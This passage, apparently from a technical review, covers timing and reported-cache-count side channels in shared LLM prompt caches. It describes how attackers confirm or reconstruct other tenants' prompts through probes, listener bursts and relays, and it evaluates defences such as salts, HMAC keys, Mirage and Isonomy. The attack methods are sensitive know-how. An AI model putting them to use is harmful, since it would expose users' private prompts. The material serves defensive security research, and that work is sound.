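If requests are assigned at random to four servers and only one holds the victim's cached prompt, four probes have a 68% chance of reaching that server at least once. Honest users also lose three-quarters of their cache hits this way, so operators often send each request to the server with the longest matching cached prefix. That routing also sends the attacker's probe to the victim's server. Pooling the cache across servers makes the choice of server matter less.

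### Where longer contexts help the attacker

Long prompts make it much easier to check whether someone has used a known document. Song and colleagues tested this over the internet with a document summariser they had built on DeepSeek's commercial service, using documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. Responses to cached documents stayed fast at every length, while responses to uncached documents took longer as the documents grew. Treating any response faster than two seconds as a sign of caching identified 89% of the documents the victim had submitted and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. If only 1 in 100 candidate documents had been submitted, though, about 15% of the flagged documents would be ones the victim had used.

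Methods that make long contexts practical can also give an attacker more time. PromptPeek fully recovered 120 of 153 role-playing prompts from Llama2-13B but all 153 from Llama3-8B, whose cache takes about a sixth of the memory per token. This let the attacker make more guesses before the victim's text was evicted. Longer retention has a similar effect. InputSnatch's 22-hour search cannot succeed against a cache that lasts five minutes, but some providers now keep caches for up to 24 hours. The victim's blocks would still have to stay in the cache throughout the search despite other users' traffic.

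Long contexts help an attacker much less with recovering unknown text. To test a guess at the next words of a private conversation, the attacker needs everything before them exactly right. If the secret comes after 100,000 tokens of somebody else's code and messages, the attacker has to know all of those tokens first. However, the attacker may be able to obtain an application's long fixed instructions.

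Even with the right opening, each further matching block shortens the response time only slightly. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, one more block of 16 tokens saves about 0.7 milliseconds near the start of a prompt. After 100,000 tokens, attention to all the earlier text raises the saving to roughly 3 milliseconds. This is far below the variation that Sun and Xiao measured on a moderately busy server, so even when a match is easy to detect as a whole, it can be very hard to extend by another block.

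SpliceLeak's timing signal was smaller in a longer prompt. A correct guess saved 1,057 milliseconds with a document of about 2,000 tokens, while reusing a document in a 16,000-token prompt saved only 464 milliseconds out of about 8,100. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the time needed to load and adjust many separate pieces of cache.

### How far the laboratory results apply

These experiments arguably gave the attacker unusually good conditions. The most successful ones used known templates or short lists that contained the answer. PromptPeek's cost tests had one user on one server that the researchers controlled, and Wu and colleagues did not try the attack on a public cloud. InputSnatch recovered far fewer complete forms under ordinary limits on time and memory. Commercial services also commonly keep each account's cache separate, which stops an attacker using another account.

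Some of the assumptions are more realistic than they look. Customers of the same application often share a prompt template, and the attacker can be one of them. Colleagues using a company's internal model may know both the template and the subject. OptiLeak shows that earlier attacks needed so many requests partly because their guesses were poor, and that attackers can make better guesses with public data and a small model. The DeepSeek experiment worked over an ordinary internet connection, and audits of commercial APIs have detected prompt caching from outside.

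It is less clear how many real prompts contain something worth stealing. Pennas and colleagues ran an automatic detector on four collections of prompts and found personal details in 19% to 76%. A small language model could guess hidden details in 23% to 53% of those prompts. But the detector also counts public facts, such as Barack Obama's name in a news article, and the guessing test involved no cache or timing. These figures suggest that private details can be guessed, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

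The objection is strongest for a stranger's free-form prompt on a busy public service, where no test described here recovered one. It is weaker for a short blank in a known form and weakest for a long document the attacker already has. In the DeepSeek experiment, the attacker and the victim were separate users of an application that sent all requests through one account, so isolation by account could not protect the victim from the attacker.

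## Separate caches for each tenant

The most direct defence against these timing attacks is to prevent tenants from hitting each other's cache entries. A provider can do this with a cache salt, which makes the same text produce different cache keys for different tenants. The tenants can still share one pool of GPU memory.

### How a salt works

Because vLLM's block keys form a chain, the salt only has to enter the first one:

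key(1) = hash( salt, tokens in block 1 )

In the earlier example, tenants A and B asked how to install Windows and Linux, and their prompts shared three blocks. If A and B have different salts, the keys for all three blocks differ even though the tokens are the same, so B's request matches none of A's blocks. The engine processes all 13 of B's tokens, and the two prompts take up eight blocks instead of five. If B sends the same prompt again, the engine still reuses B's own blocks.

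An attacker would need A's salt or a hash collision to match A's blocks. Sun and Xiao conclude that separate salts for each account leak nothing under their two-world definition, as long as the victim meets the definition's conditions on answer lengths and later requests.

vLLM gained this feature in 2025. A contributor with the user name dr75 (2025) submitted the code in April. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), followed on 29 May and rated the leak 2.6 out of 10, or low, partly because it considered the attack complex.

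Salts are still optional and off by default. For servers with several tenants, vLLM recommends adding a salt to every request, using a random secret of about 256 bits for each user or group. An account name is a poor salt because an attacker could guess it and put it in their own request. A public service should therefore set the salt itself after checking the customer's API key, and discard any value the customer supplied.

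Salts protect only the caches whose keys include them. vLLM keeps processed images in separate caches, so tenants who supply their own image identifiers still need unguessable ones. Sun and Xiao also warn of external cache stores that drop the salt from their keys. An operator who adds such a store to a salted engine could bring back the leak without changing the engine's settings.

### Deriving salts from a secret

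An operator with many tenants can calculate salts instead of storing a list of them. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, proposes this in a system called KVGov, published in August:

salt = HMAC( server secret, tenant's ID )

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key, so nobody without the server's secret can calculate another tenant's salt. The calculation added 1.3 microseconds in a test on a laptop. Anyone who stole the secret could calculate every salt, and replacing the secret would make all existing cache entries unusable.

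Addagada measured the timing leak on real hardware but tested the defence only in simulation. Three simulated attacks always succeeded without salts and never with them. Addagada describes these results as checks on the simulation, since they follow directly from its design. The security argument depends on the hash function. The simulation is more informative about a weaker defence, which clears the cache at the end of each session. Two of the attacks still succeeded against it, in 19.5% and 9.8% of trials.

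### Where providers set the boundary

Services that limit cache reuse to one customer differ in how they define a customer. A 2025 audit by Gu and colleagues found several services that shared caches between customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have since introduced separate caches for each account or organisation. OpenAI had already ruled out sharing between organisations when it announced prompt caching.

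*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the cache scopes that several providers documented in August 2026. The table adds those from Microsoft's and Google Cloud's documentation, and from Fahey's account of Groq and Fireworks, two companies that host open models.

| Service | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Everyone in one organisation, across all its projects |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | One Azure subscription |
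| Anthropic API and two partner platforms | One workspace within an organisation |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | One organisation |
| Claude on Google Cloud | One organisation according to Anthropic, one project according to Google |
| Gemini API | One project |
| Groq and Fireworks, late 2025 | One organisation |

A company that wants to keep its legal department's prompts from other employees can use a separate workspace at Anthropic or a separate project on Gemini. At OpenAI, it would need a second organisation, not just a separate project, and OpenAI creates one only on request.

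The two companies' documentation for Claude on Google Cloud differs on whether a customer's projects share a cache. Until the discrepancy is resolved, a customer with several projects there is safer assuming that they do.

### What the separation costs

vLLM's two accounts of the cost seem to conflict. Its design document promises protection "without compromising performance", while its security guide warns that salts make the cache less efficient. Both can be right, because adding a salt takes almost no time but loses the cross-tenant hits.

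The size of the loss depends on how often each tenant reuses its own cache. Suppose *M* tenants use an application whose prompts all begin with the same *L* tokens, and each sends *r* requests before its copy expires. With a shared cache, the engine processes the opening once. With salts, it does so once for each tenant, which adds

(*M* − 1) × *L* / (*M* × *r*) ≈ *L* / *r* tokens per request

If tenants' prompts share a 2,000-token opening, separate caches add about 20 tokens of processing per request when each tenant sends 100 requests, but nearly 2,000 when each sends only one.

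Addagada measured how much a single lost cache hit can slow a response. On an A100 GPU running a 7-billion-parameter model, with a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. With 1,447 shared tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. A chatbot user might not notice a delay of a tenth of a second, but the GPU spends most of that time on work it could have skipped.

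Separate copies also take up memory. For Llama-3.1-8B, 2,000 tokens of cache occupy 250 MiB, so 100 tenants with the same 2,000-token opening would need about 24 GiB for separate copies, instead of 250 MiB for a shared one. The 24 GiB is around two-fifths of the memory left on an H100 after the model's weights are loaded. The extra copies can push other blocks out of the cache, so salts may also indirectly reduce tenants' self-hits.

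Agents lose the least from separate caches because they rely on self-hits. Willison (2026) quotes a developer of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who credits this kind of reuse with making long-running agents feasible. In the 100-turn session that cost about $4, writing the first 2,000 tokens to the cache instead of reading another tenant's copy would add about 2 cents.

Separate caches most affect short requests with a long common opening. Suppose a customer asks a 100-token question after 8,000 tokens of standard instructions. At the same Anthropic prices, the input would cost about 0.24 cents if the instructions came from another tenant's cache, and 6.5 cents if the model had to process them again.

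Sun and colleagues estimated the cost for a more realistic mix by adding the standard instructions of coding agents, 1,553 to 8,523 tokens long, to the start of 5,713 requests from 3,000 public chatbot conversations. Complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a fully shared cache, calculated from assumed prices of a tenth of the normal price for cache reads and 1.25 times the normal price for writes. The conversations averaged fewer than two requests each, so there were few chances for self-hits. An actual coding agent, with dozens of turns per session, would probably lose much less from separation.

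Losing cache hits can also reduce how much a customer is allowed to send. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache towards its limit on input tokens per minute, so a customer whose instructions must be processed again reaches that limit sooner.

### Sharing only the common opening

Much of this overhead comes from text that isn't private, such as an application's standard instructions. Addagada therefore proposes a second version of KVGov that adds the salt later in the prompt. Blocks before a chosen point have ordinary keys, which all tenants share. The salt enters the first block after that point, and every later key depends on it.

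Addagada estimates that this version keeps 93% of the benefit of a shared cache. The figure comes from one example, a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, and from this extrapolation:

time to first token ≈ 32.8 + 149.6 × (private tokens / 2,119) milliseconds

This gives 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 for a fully cached prompt and 149.6 for an uncached one. With 1,500 shared tokens and 619 private ones, the estimated benefit falls to 63%. The benefit depends mostly on how much of the prompt is shared, which is 94% in the first example and 71% in the second, so these estimates are a poor guide to what a service with different prompts would save. Addagada has not yet measured the method in a working engine, and vLLM can't currently run it because its salt always enters the first block.

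Sun and colleagues studied a similar split with their chatbot conversations. Sharing only the agents' standard instructions added 1.7% to 2.5% overhead compared with sharing everything. In their design, the operator approves a fixed list of public templates, and everything else is private by default, including search results, tool output and instructions written for one user. If a block contains both the end of a template and the start of a private message, the whole block has to be private.

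As Sun and Xiao point out, an attacker can still find out whether anyone has recently used a shared template. Addagada argues that the shared blocks reveal nothing about individual tenants because they are identical for every tenant. This argument is reasonable for the published instructions of a popular coding agent, but less convincing for a template that only a few companies use. If a competitor obtains a bank's confidential instructions for a new product, a cache hit could confirm that the product is in use. An operator should therefore share a template only if both its text and its use are public.

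### Many customers behind one account

A relay has its own customer accounts but forwards requests to model providers under its own credentials. As with resellers, isolating caches by provider account therefore doesn't separate the relay's customers from each other.

OpenRouter, one of the largest relays, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month. Fahey tested it between 12 November and 8 December 2025 and presented the results in May 2026. The study covered one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. A simulated victim sent a random prompt of 4,096 tokens. A simulated attacker then sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens and checked the response time and the number of cached tokens the provider reported. Fahey repeated this 250 times for each arrangement.

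| Provider | Different accounts, direct access | Different OpenRouter accounts | OpenRouter with separate provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Hits in 100% of tests, from reported token counts | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear difference in response times (*p* ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Hits in 4.8% of tests, from reported token counts | No sharing detected |

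The last column refers to an OpenRouter option that lets customers use their own provider credentials. This option stopped the sharing, so the cause was probably OpenRouter's use of common credentials, not the forwarding. OpenAI's 4.8% is low, but two random prompts of this length would practically never match by chance. Fahey reported the findings to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged them and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access.

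The reported token counts make this leak easier to exploit than the timing attacks. Providers include the counts so that customers can check their bills. An attacker using a relay can read them and doesn't have to separate a timing difference of a few milliseconds from network noise.

### The KeyPooling measurements

Sun and colleagues investigated where relays lose track of their customers. They ran five open-source relay programs (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API), each with two customers and one shared provider credential. Every test used four requests:

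1. Customer A sends a new, random prompt. The provider should report no cached tokens.
2. Customer B sends the same prompt. Any cached tokens must come from A's request.
3. A repeats the prompt, which confirms that the provider cached it.
4. B sends an unrelated prompt, which should again have no cached tokens.

With OpenAI, all five programs produced the sequence 0, 1,408, 1,408, 0, so B read A's cache each time. All five also leaked with Anthropic. By default, none of them chooses a provider credential based on the customer. Three pick a new credential for every request, so buying more credentials spreads each customer's prompts across more caches without separating the customers.

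The group also tested OpenRouter in mid-2026. On one route, customers could read each other's cache in all five tests that used OpenRouter's credentials and in none of the five that used their own. The broader sample was the 28 closed chat models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 during one week. Twelve had at least one route with cross-customer hits, one had none on the tested route, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. The 12 leaking models accounted for 33.7% of the tokens sent to the 28 models and 7.1% of all OpenRouter traffic. These shares reflect the models' popularity, and the fraction of requests exposed could be much lower, because a model can have several routes and the study used only one pair of accounts.

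A relay can also send requests to another relay. In one test, the outer relay gave two customers separate identities, but the inner relay replaced both identities with its own, so the customers shared a cache again. When the inner relay kept the original identities, the sharing stopped. A customer therefore can't tell whether its cache is separate by checking only the outer relay's settings.

In the most serious result, the attacker recovered a short secret. The group's victim account sent a known text of about 960 words followed by eight secret words, each chosen from four possibilities. The attacker tried the four candidates at every position, and the correct one raised the reported count by one token. The attacker recovered all eight words in order, using 258 requests including controls. The attacker already knew the preceding text and the candidates, and this route reported counts to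 the nearest token. Two later attempts with eight candidates per position stopped without an answer because a response missed the cache. Some routes report only multiples of 128 tokens, which hides most single-word matches.

Confirming a known text is easier. Providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens, and the standard instructions of coding agents can reach that length before any private text begins. The researchers found that all 17 sets of published instructions they examined were long enough.

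### Why relays can't simply open more accounts

A relay could give each customer a separate account with the provider, but providers limit how many it can have. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI doesn't let customers create extra organisations themselves. A relay with 1,000 customers and 100 workspaces has to put about ten customers in each. This reduces the pairs of customers who share a cache from 499,500 to 4,500, but every customer still shares with nine others. The attacker also learns more from a positive result, because the text came from one of nine customers instead of one of 999.

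Some relays resell access to consumer subscriptions, which have no workspaces or projects. Everyone who uses the same subscription shares its cache, and the relay has no setting to separate them. OpenAI's terms prohibit this kind of resale.

### Passing the boundary to the engine

Salts could remove this limit, since an engine can use any number of them. But the provider doesn't know which relay customer sent a request, and the relay may not know which employee or patient it concerns. Sun and Xiao therefore propose that whoever knows which requests must be kept apart send an isolation key with each one, and that the engine use this key as a salt. Fahey similarly suggests that OpenRouter pass on a separate identifier for each user.

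Sun and colleagues describe how a relay could create such a key. The relay computes an HMAC from its own secret, the customer's verified identity, the model, the provider and a version number, and keeps 128 bits of the result. Even with 10 million customers, the chance that any two get the same key is about 1 in 10²⁵. The relay ignores any key a customer supplies, because the customer might supply someone else's.

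That rule creates a problem when the customer is itself an application with many users. A hospital, for example, may want to separate its patients' prompts from each other, but a relay that ignores the hospital's keys would put them all in one cache. One solution is for each layer to combine the key it receives with the identity it has verified:

new key = HMAC( relay's secret, verified customer, key received )

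The hospital can then divide its own cache as finely as it likes but can never access another customer's. More divisions mean fewer cache hits, so the hospital might use one key per patient for medical notes and one shared key for general questions.

The key has to reach the cache on every route, including retries and backup providers. In a local test where customers chose different values for an existing cache field, four of the five relay programs kept them apart, but LiteLLM's chat interface dropped the field. If a relay can't pass the key along a backup route, it should return an error instead of sending the request without it.

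vLLM accepts a salt with each request, but none of the commercial providers in the KeyPooling study offers customers an equivalent that guarantees isolation. OpenAI's prompt_cache_key field influences which server handles a request. When NewAPI filled a routing field of this kind with a separate HMAC value for each customer, cross-customer hits on OpenAI fell from three out of three tests to none, and customers could still reuse their own cached prompts. But OpenAI describes the field as a way to improve hit rates, and requests with different values can still reach the same server. Until providers enforce cache separation by key, a relay customer with confidential prompts is safer using its own provider credentials, even if that means giving up the relay's pricing and combined billing.

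## Shared caches that try to hide their hits

With separate caches, no tenant can benefit from another's cached text. Several research designs instead keep one shared cache and try to make cross-tenant hits harmless. Some limit which text tenants can share. Others let every request use the cache but delay the answers so that a hit looks like a miss.

### Sharing only part of the text

SafeKV, a design from 2025, keeps each new block private until a detector classifies its text as not sensitive. CachePrune, from 2026, also shares only text that it classifies as harmless. Its strictest setting shares only fixed system prompts and the documents that an application retrieves and adds to a user's question.

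Detectors make mistakes. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran the Early Bird timing attack on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The attack found the first token of a hidden detail in 6.2% of cases without a defence, 2.0% with SafeKV and 0.5% with separate caches. SafeKV also prevents tenants from reusing each other's cached text that it marks as sensitive. When 64 tenants shared a sensitive opening on a nearly full server, the first output token took 1,777 ms with SafeKV and 542 ms with unprotected sharing. On public text, the two times were almost equal.

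CacheSolidarity restricts sharing based on who reuses a text rather than what the text contains. It records which account wrote each block. The first time another account hits the block, CacheSolidarity serves the hit and flags the block. After that, requests from other accounts can't reuse anything past the flagged block. This should stop an attacker who extends a guess piece by piece. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than with a separate cache for each user. CacheSolidarity turns the protection on only when hits and misses take noticeably different times.

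### Delaying the answers

Gu and colleagues, who audited commercial services in 2025, suggested delaying each cache hit until it takes as long as a miss. The GPU still skips the cached work, so the provider can use that time for other requests. Addagada's KVGov can instead add random timing noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms. This stopped the attack in a simulation where hits took 5 ms and misses 50 ms. A design by Fonseca and colleagues releases first tokens only at fixed intervals.

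Simple delay rules can make responses very slow on a busy cluster. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, replayed several of them on records from two servers. Holding every first token until a fixed time after the request arrived hid the hits only when that time was 4.5 seconds, which added 2.26 seconds to the average response. Three rules that delayed only hits failed at every setting tested, because waiting times varied too much for a delayed hit to look like a miss.

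### Mirage

Mirage delays answers only when someone appears to be guessing. Reconstructing a secret normally takes many guesses after the same opening, so Mirage counts how many different continuations a user sends after an opening that the operator considers sensitive. With the default settings, the count changes like this:

new score = 0.995^(seconds since the last request) × old score + 1 for a new continuation

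Repeating a continuation does not raise the score. Mirage starts to delay answers when the score exceeds 1. Suppose an attacker knows the opening of a patient's record and guesses "diabetes" as the next word. The score rises to 1, and the answer comes at normal speed. One second later the attacker guesses "asthma", the score rises to 1.995, and Mirage delays the answer. If the attacker then stops, the score takes a little over two minutes to fall back to 1.

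During such a lockdown, Mirage holds the first token until the 97th percentile of the times it has recently measured for misses of that length. It delays all later tokens by the same amount, because otherwise they would arrive in a burst after the first one and reveal the delay.

Yan and Zhang prove that an attacker's advantage per delayed probe is at most δ, the remaining difference between the response times of hits and misses. The proof assumes that Mirage counts all of the attacker's guesses under the same opening, and that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more. They estimate δ at about 0.06 from a classifier's results on the 1.8-billion-parameter model. Applying the same conversion to their strongest classifier's results on a 14-billion-parameter model would give about 0.26, though their scoring method can exaggerate small differences.

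Mirage cut Early Bird's success rate on the larger model from 92.4% to 0.2%. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a lockdown raised the median time to first token from about 150 to 418 ms, but a first visitor noticed no delay. Under heavy load, the server completed about 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches.

Ordinary users can look like attackers if they all ask different questions about the same sensitive document. When Mirage used one counter for all users, it delayed 93% of such requests, and they took 87 ms instead of 25 ms. Yan and Zhang recommend a separate counter for each verified user, which removed these delays in a simulation. However, an attacker with ten verified accounts would then apparently get ten undelayed guesses.

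### Isonomy

Isonomy hides hits from the start and sets a separate release time for each request. By default it treats every request as its own trust domain, so it hides hits on the customer's own earlier prompts too. A customer can opt requests from one account into a common group, within which hits can be visible.

For each hidden hit, Isonomy calculates when the answer would have been ready if the cache had held only blocks written by the request's own group. This hypothetical request without the hit is the miss twin. The twin might have run on a different server, because routers favor servers that already hold the start of the prompt. Isonomy therefore chooses the twin's server without using hidden cache entries, while the real request can still run wherever its text is cached.

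In prediction mode, Isonomy calculates how long each of the twin's steps would have taken:

duration = *a*₀ + *a*₁ *N* + *a*₂ Σ *n*ᵢ (*s*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ/2)

*N* is the number of tokens in the step, of which *n*ᵢ belong to request *i* and start at position *s*ᵢ in its prompt. The last term is the time spent on attention to earlier tokens. After correction for each server's recent speed, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 2.2 to 2.4 ms per step. Isonomy adds a random margin to the predicted time and releases the answer then, or when it is ready if that is later. It handles misses the same way. If every hit is ready before the earliest possible release time and the assumed distribution of prediction errors is correct, the attacker's advantage from one probe is at most 0.01.

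In execution mode, a placeholder takes the twin's place in the queue and reserves the token positions that the hit would skip. Isonomy fills those positions with work from other waiting requests where it fits, and with meaningless tokens elsewhere. It releases the answer when the placeholder finishes, so it doesn't have to predict how long the skipped work would have taken.

Sun and Xiao measured throughput at high load on two servers, as a share of the throughput with unprotected sharing. Both Isonomy columns are for the default setting, which isolates every request.

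| Workload | Separate cache per account | Isonomy, prediction | Isonomy, execution | No reuse at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly customers' own earlier text | 0.945 | 0.984 | 0.480 | 0.381 |
| More documents used by several accounts | 0.802 | 0.977 | 0.518 | 0.434 |
| Public trace without account labels | – | 0.984 | 0.770 | 0.720 |

Prediction mode does better than separate caches because the GPU skips nearly all of the repeated work. On the first workload, it delayed hits by 340 ms and misses by 19 ms on average. Execution mode is much slower because it often finds no waiting request that fits. On the first workload, 39% of the tokens it computed were filler. When each conversation shared a group, filler fell to 4% and throughput matched that of unprotected sharing.

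The attacker's own first-token times revealed very little. For hits of 7,168 tokens, the estimated advantage was at most 0.003 in either mode on up to eight servers, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 without protection. For hits of 16,384 tokens, it was at most 0.07, compared with 0.93 to 0.98, but each comparison used only a few hundred probes. Models that use different parts of their network for different text need extra care. On one such model, execution mode leaked hits with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87 until the filler repeated the hit's own text.

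### Where the saved time goes

Most of these defences deal only with the response to the request that hits the cache. In their earlier paper, Sun and Xiao found that the GPU time saved by a hit also affects the response times of the requests behind it.

Suppose a server that hosts the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one L40S GPU is idle. The attacker sends a probe that begins with 1,024 tokens of guessed text, then immediately sends 16 short requests with unrelated text. Each of these "listeners" is limited to one output token.

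1. If the text isn't in the cache, the server processes its 1,024 tokens while the listeners wait.
2. If the text is in the cache, the server skips them and starts on the listeners 68 to 69 ms sooner.
3. The listeners need the same work in both cases, so every one of them finishes 68 to 69 ms earlier after a hit.

Each listener gains the full 68 ms, just as everyone in a queue moves up when someone at the front leaves. Holding back the probe's own answer doesn't hide this gain, because the attacker can ignore that answer and look only at the listeners.

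Even a hit on one 16-token block can delay or speed up the listeners by a whole step. Suppose the server processes at most 2,048 tokens per step, the probe has 16 guessed tokens and 48 new ones, the first listener has 2,000 tokens, and the others have 2,048 each. After a hit, the probe's 48 new tokens and the first listener's 2,000 exactly fill one step. After a miss, the server must also process the 16 guessed tokens, so the first listener's last 16 tokens move to the next step. That step then has no room for the second listener's last 16 tokens, which move to the step after it, and so on.

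In one such experiment, seven of eight listeners finished 156 to 162 ms earlier after a cache hit than after a miss. The eighth finished only about 30 ms earlier, because after a miss its leftover tokens ran in a short step of their own. Timing the listeners gave the attacker an advantage of 0.987, compared with only 0.07 from the probe's response time.

### Reading hits on a busy server

Other customers' requests take up part of each step, so on a busy server the attacker has to count steps instead of measuring absolute times. The attacker sends short listeners before and after the probe. Listeners that finish in the same step return together, which shows how many of the attacker's tokens fit into each step. After a miss, the probe uses more of that space, so the next group contains fewer listeners. The burst takes 20 requests for a text of 4,096 tokens, 52 for 1,024 tokens and 176 for 256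 tokens.

The method works reliably if nobody else's request arrives in the middle of the burst. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of *λ* per second, the chance that none arrives within *w* seconds is

e^(−*λw*)

At half the server's capacity, other customers sent 2.27 requests per second. If the attacker's burst takes 0.098 seconds, the chance that no other request interrupts it is e^(−0.22), or about 80%. This alone would guarantee an advantage of only about 0.6. The measured advantage was much higher because most interruptions don't spoil the reading.

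Sun and Xiao tested the method with recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Except where the table shows otherwise, the router sent each request to the server that held the largest share of its text.

| Hardware | Length of cached text in tokens | Advantage at a quarter of capacity | Advantage at half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One L40S server | 256 to 4,096 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
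| Two L40S servers | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Two L40S servers | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Four L40S servers | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four L40S servers | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Four L40S servers, requests sent to each in turn | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Two RTX PRO 6000 servers | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| One H100 server | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| One H100 server | 16,384 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

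Results for the single L40S server come from two runs with an improved design. In the first run, some requests were missing from the end of the burst, and the advantage for 256-token texts was as low as 0.50. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across all runs.

The advantage is lower in some rows because the victim's text was no longer in the cache. The 70-billion-parameter model had so little spare memory that the attacker's requests pushed that text out in 37% to 54% of trials at half capacity. Sending requests to each server in turn also lowers the advantage, but it reduces cache hits, as described earlier.

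Larger steps make short texts harder to detect, because the attacker needs more listeners to fill each step. On the RTX PRO 6000, which processes up to 8,192 tokens per step by default, the advantage for a text of 1,024 tokens was at most 0.45. The attack only confirms a text that the attacker has already guessed. Sun and Xiao didn't use it to reconstruct an unknown prompt, and they didn't test it on a commercial service or on servers that share one pool of cached data.

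### Testing the defences with listeners

Gu and colleagues' proposal hides the hit but leaves the queue unchanged. Sun and Xiao considered a perfect version, in which the probe's answer looks exactly like a miss. The listeners still gave an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on idle vLLM and SGLang servers.

KVGov's noise of 20 ms fails because the attacker can average it out. With 16 listeners, the noise in their average response time is only 20/√16 = 5 ms, while a hit of 1,024 tokens moves the average by 68 ms. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the attacker's advantage from this average is

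advantage = 2Φ( shift / (2 × noise in the average) ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A hit of 256 tokens shifts the listeners by only about 10 ms, so the formula gives 2Φ(1) − 1 = 0.68, close to the measured 0.67. For hits of 1,024 tokens or more, the measured advantage was 0.986 to 0.989. To bring it down to 0.1 with random delays, the average delay would have to be 9 to 16 times the shift, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per answer.

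Fixed release intervals have a similar weakness. The attacker can time a listener so that it is early enough for a particular release if it hits the cache, but just too late if it misses.

SafeKV and CachePrune still reveal the use of any text they let tenants share, and an attacker can learn a lot about a private question from a harmless document. Sun and Xiao set up a question-answering system with 429 passages from Wikipedia. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question tried to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing.

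CacheSolidarity serves the first hit by another account normally, and the listeners detected that hit with an advantage of about 0.98. CacheSolidarity's flags also created a new leak, because a flag's location affects how much of a later prompt the server can reuse. An attacker could use the flag to detect the victim's request with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

Sun and Xiao kept the protection on throughout these tests because the public code lacks the component that switches it on and off. They also fixed a fault that left old flags on blocks after the server had reused them for other text. At half capacity, the missing component might turn the protection off while the listeners can still detect a text of 1,024 tokens, because a probe's own response time gives little information about the text.

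### Why a visible benefit gives the hit away

Better delay rules can't fully solve this problem. A tenant benefits from someone else's cached text only through what it receives from the service, such as a faster answer or a lower bill. If that benefit depends on whether someone else has sent the text, the tenant can use it to find out whether someone has.

Sun and Xiao's theorem puts a number on this. Suppose that no attacker within the provider's rate limits can tell the hit world from the miss world with an advantage above *ε*, and that *k* other accounts have sent the same text. Take any measure of a tenant's service whose values stay within a range of width *R*, such as response time up to a timeout. On average, the other accounts' copies of the text can improve it by at most

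*R* × *k* × *ε*

The proof replaces the text in the other accounts' requests with new text, one account at a time. Each replacement is a two-world comparison with the tenant as the observer, so it changes what the tenant sees by at most *ε*. After *k* replacements, no other account has sent the original text, and the tenant can no longer benefit from it.

For example, if responses take at most 2 seconds and *ε* is 0.01, a text that one other account has sent can save a tenant at most 2,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 20 ms on average. If four other accounts have sent it, the limit is 80 ms, more than the 68 ms that a hit of 1,024 tokens saves on the L40S. The limit is therefore strict for rare text but loose for popular text, unless the permitted leakage is very small. At zero leakage, tenants save no time from each other's text, however many have sent it.

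The theorem covers tenants who stay within the rate limits, and the accounts whose text they reuse must meet the two-world definition's conditions on answer lengths and later requests. Sun and Xiao leave open whether a provider could give the benefit to very large customers while hiding it from everyone else.

### The price of perfect hiding

In principle, a provider can eliminate leakage and keep the saving from a shared cache for itself. It would run a simulated copy of its scheduler that treats every cross-tenant hit as a miss. The real GPU skips the cached work, then waits for the simulated step to end before releasing the results. Customers get the same response times as with separate caches, while the provider saves some electricity because the GPU is idle while it waits.

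This works only under strict conditions. The proof covers a single server and assumes that no answer depends on the other requests in the batch, which isn't true of the tested version of vLLM. The provider also needs exact timers and a fixed limit on how long each step can take.

Small imperfections are enough to reveal the hits that a cache tries to hide. A GPU runs faster after a pause, so the idle time left by a hit speeds up the next steps. In a test that allowed each step 2% extra time, this gave the attacker an advantage of 0.55. With 5% extra time the leak disappeared, but it came back in a repeat of the test with slightly different calibration. This time the cause was timers that fired about 10 microseconds late, with the exact delay depending on how long the GPU had been idle.

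The provider also doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to wait for the longest plausible time in every step that could contain a hit, even if there is none. A full step on the L40S takes about 156 ms. If the uncertainty is 0.13% of a step, each pause lasts 0.2 ms, and after about 50 seconds the pauses add up to the 68 ms saved by one hit of 1,024 tokens. If the uncertainty is 16%, this takes 0.4 seconds. With more hits, there is less pause time per hit, but the pauses reduce how many requests the server can handle, and the GPU sits idle during the time they hide.

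These figures assume that the queue is always full and that every step could contain a hit. Sun and Xiao's proof of the minimum overhead applies only to designs that pause or hold back results, not to those that reorder requests or fill the gap with other work of the same shape.

### Do Mirage and Isonomy escape these limits?

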